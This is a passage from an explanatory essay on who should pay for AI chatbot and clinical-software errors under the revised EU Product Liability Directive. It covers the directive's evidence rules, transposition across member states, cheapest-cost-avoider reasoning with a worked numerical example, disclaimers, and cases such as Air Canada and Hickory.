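Moffatt's loss was purely financial, so a European customer in his position would still need another kind of claim, such as breach of contract. Most victims of a fake bank page would also have to rely on other laws. Companies can't claim at all, because the directive compensates only people, so it offers little to the usual targets of slopsquatting.

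For the losses it covers, the directive makes it easier to prove a claim against a company that holds most of the evidence. Courts will be able to order the company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, a court may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut the presumption. The presumption could help a patient who had a heart attack after a faulty risk score, for example, because it would be hard to show that the right score would have led to treatment that prevented the heart attack.

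The new rules are due to apply to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones. Developers replace their chatbots' models so often that the new rules could soon cover many existing chatbots.

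Each of the 27 member states also has to write the directive into its own law. When Reed Smith counted, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 had prepared drafts, seven had taken preliminary steps, and five, including Fernando's home country of Spain, had made no known public progress. Several parliaments expected to vote in the autumn, so the number that have finished has probably risen. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to sue under the old national rules for a while.

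States generally may not make the rules stricter or looser, but they have some choices. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Finland will not allow this defence. The defence may not help chatbot developers much anyway, because they have long known that language models invent facts, even if they could not have predicted a particular invention.

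### The case for charging the cheapest preventer

The directive's preamble defends liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology. Another argument is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented the error most cheaply, because that party then has a financial reason to prevent it. Legal scholars call this party the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose an assistant gives out a million business phone numbers a year, 3% of them are wrong, and each wrong number costs the user $5. The total loss is $150,000. Users can't tell which numbers are wrong, so they would have to check all of them. If each check takes 20 cents' worth of time, checking would cost $200,000, more than it would save. The developer could prevent the mistakes by spending $50,000 to compare every number with a business register.

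If users bear the loss, they sensibly don't check, and the developer has no direct financial reason to check either, so the mistakes continue. Making the developer bear the loss prevents the mistakes, because the developer will then spend $50,000 to avoid paying $150,000.

Which party can prevent an error at the lowest cost depends on the error, and there may be more than one. In Hickory, Google could have corrected its map for every driver who used it. Whoever was responsible for the bridge could have put up a solid barrier, which would also have protected drivers with other maps or none. A court that held only one of them liable would weaken the other's reason to act.

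### Three objections

Users make the final decision, such as whether to follow a route. This is a good reason to hold them responsible when they had a real chance to notice the mistake, as the Hamburg driver did when he passed red lights on the ramp at Caputh, but a poor reason when they lacked the information to decide well. Moffatt, for example, chose to buy his ticket after a chatbot had misinformed him about the terms. Unlike North Carolina's contributory negligence rule, a rule that divides the loss between a careless user and a careless company can reflect these differences.

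Liability could also lead companies to withdraw useful advice. Suppose the developer in the example earns 10 cents per number, or $100,000 a year. It can afford the $50,000 check. But if no register existed, it would owe $150,000 for mistakes it could not prevent, so it would do better to stop answering. If each answer saves a user 50 cents of searching, users would lose a service worth $350,000 to them after allowing for its mistakes. The developer would still stop because it pays for the harm but collects only a small part of the benefit.

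One solution is to make the developer pay only if it skipped a check that was worth its cost. It would then verify the phone numbers it could and keep answering the other questions. But victims would have to prove which checks were available inside a system they can't see, a difficulty that liability without fault avoids. Some refusals to answer would also be welcome, since a user is better off with no bank address than with an invented one.

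A general notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" seems to change behaviour little and gives users no real choice about a particular risk, though companies may argue that users who have read it have accepted the risk. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclaimers offer organisations only limited legal protection. If a notice transferred the whole loss, the developer in the example could save $50,000 by displaying one. Fernando could not have consented to the risk, because the chatbot showed the notice to other people.

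Users who proceed after a specific warning have more plausibly consented to the risk than those who saw only a general one. A user who reads "We could not verify this number; the official one is on your bill" knows which answer to doubt and has an easy way to check it. If they call the unverified number anyway, it is reasonable for them to bear more of the loss.

### Different intermediaries, different answers

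It is easiest to decide who should pay when the mistake comes from a company's own chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot covered a limited subject. The airline had the correct answers, the customer had no better source, and the airline stood to profit from the ticket. It makes sense for such a company to bear the whole loss when its chatbot misstates its terms, and to settle with its software supplier by contract if the supplier was at fault.

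The case is weaker for a free general assistant, which answers questions on almost every subject and earns little from each. Full liability for every mistake could remove a lot of good advice. But there is a strong argument for making the developer pay when it skips an easy check, such as looking up a bank's address in an official register, or ignores a specific report, as Google allegedly did in Hickory. The user would bear more of the loss from open-ended advice that nobody could easily verify.

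Responsibility for the mistakes of a clinician's tool varies within a single product. Only the supplier could have corrected the QRISK2 fault for every practice, and doctors had little chance of noticing it. But a doctor is better placed to notice that a suggested drug is dangerous for the patient. Hospitals share responsibility because they choose the software and decide how much time doctors get to check it. If jurors blame the radiologist whenever the AI was right, suppliers and hospitals may have too little reason to reduce false alerts, even though these lead radiologists to ignore true ones.
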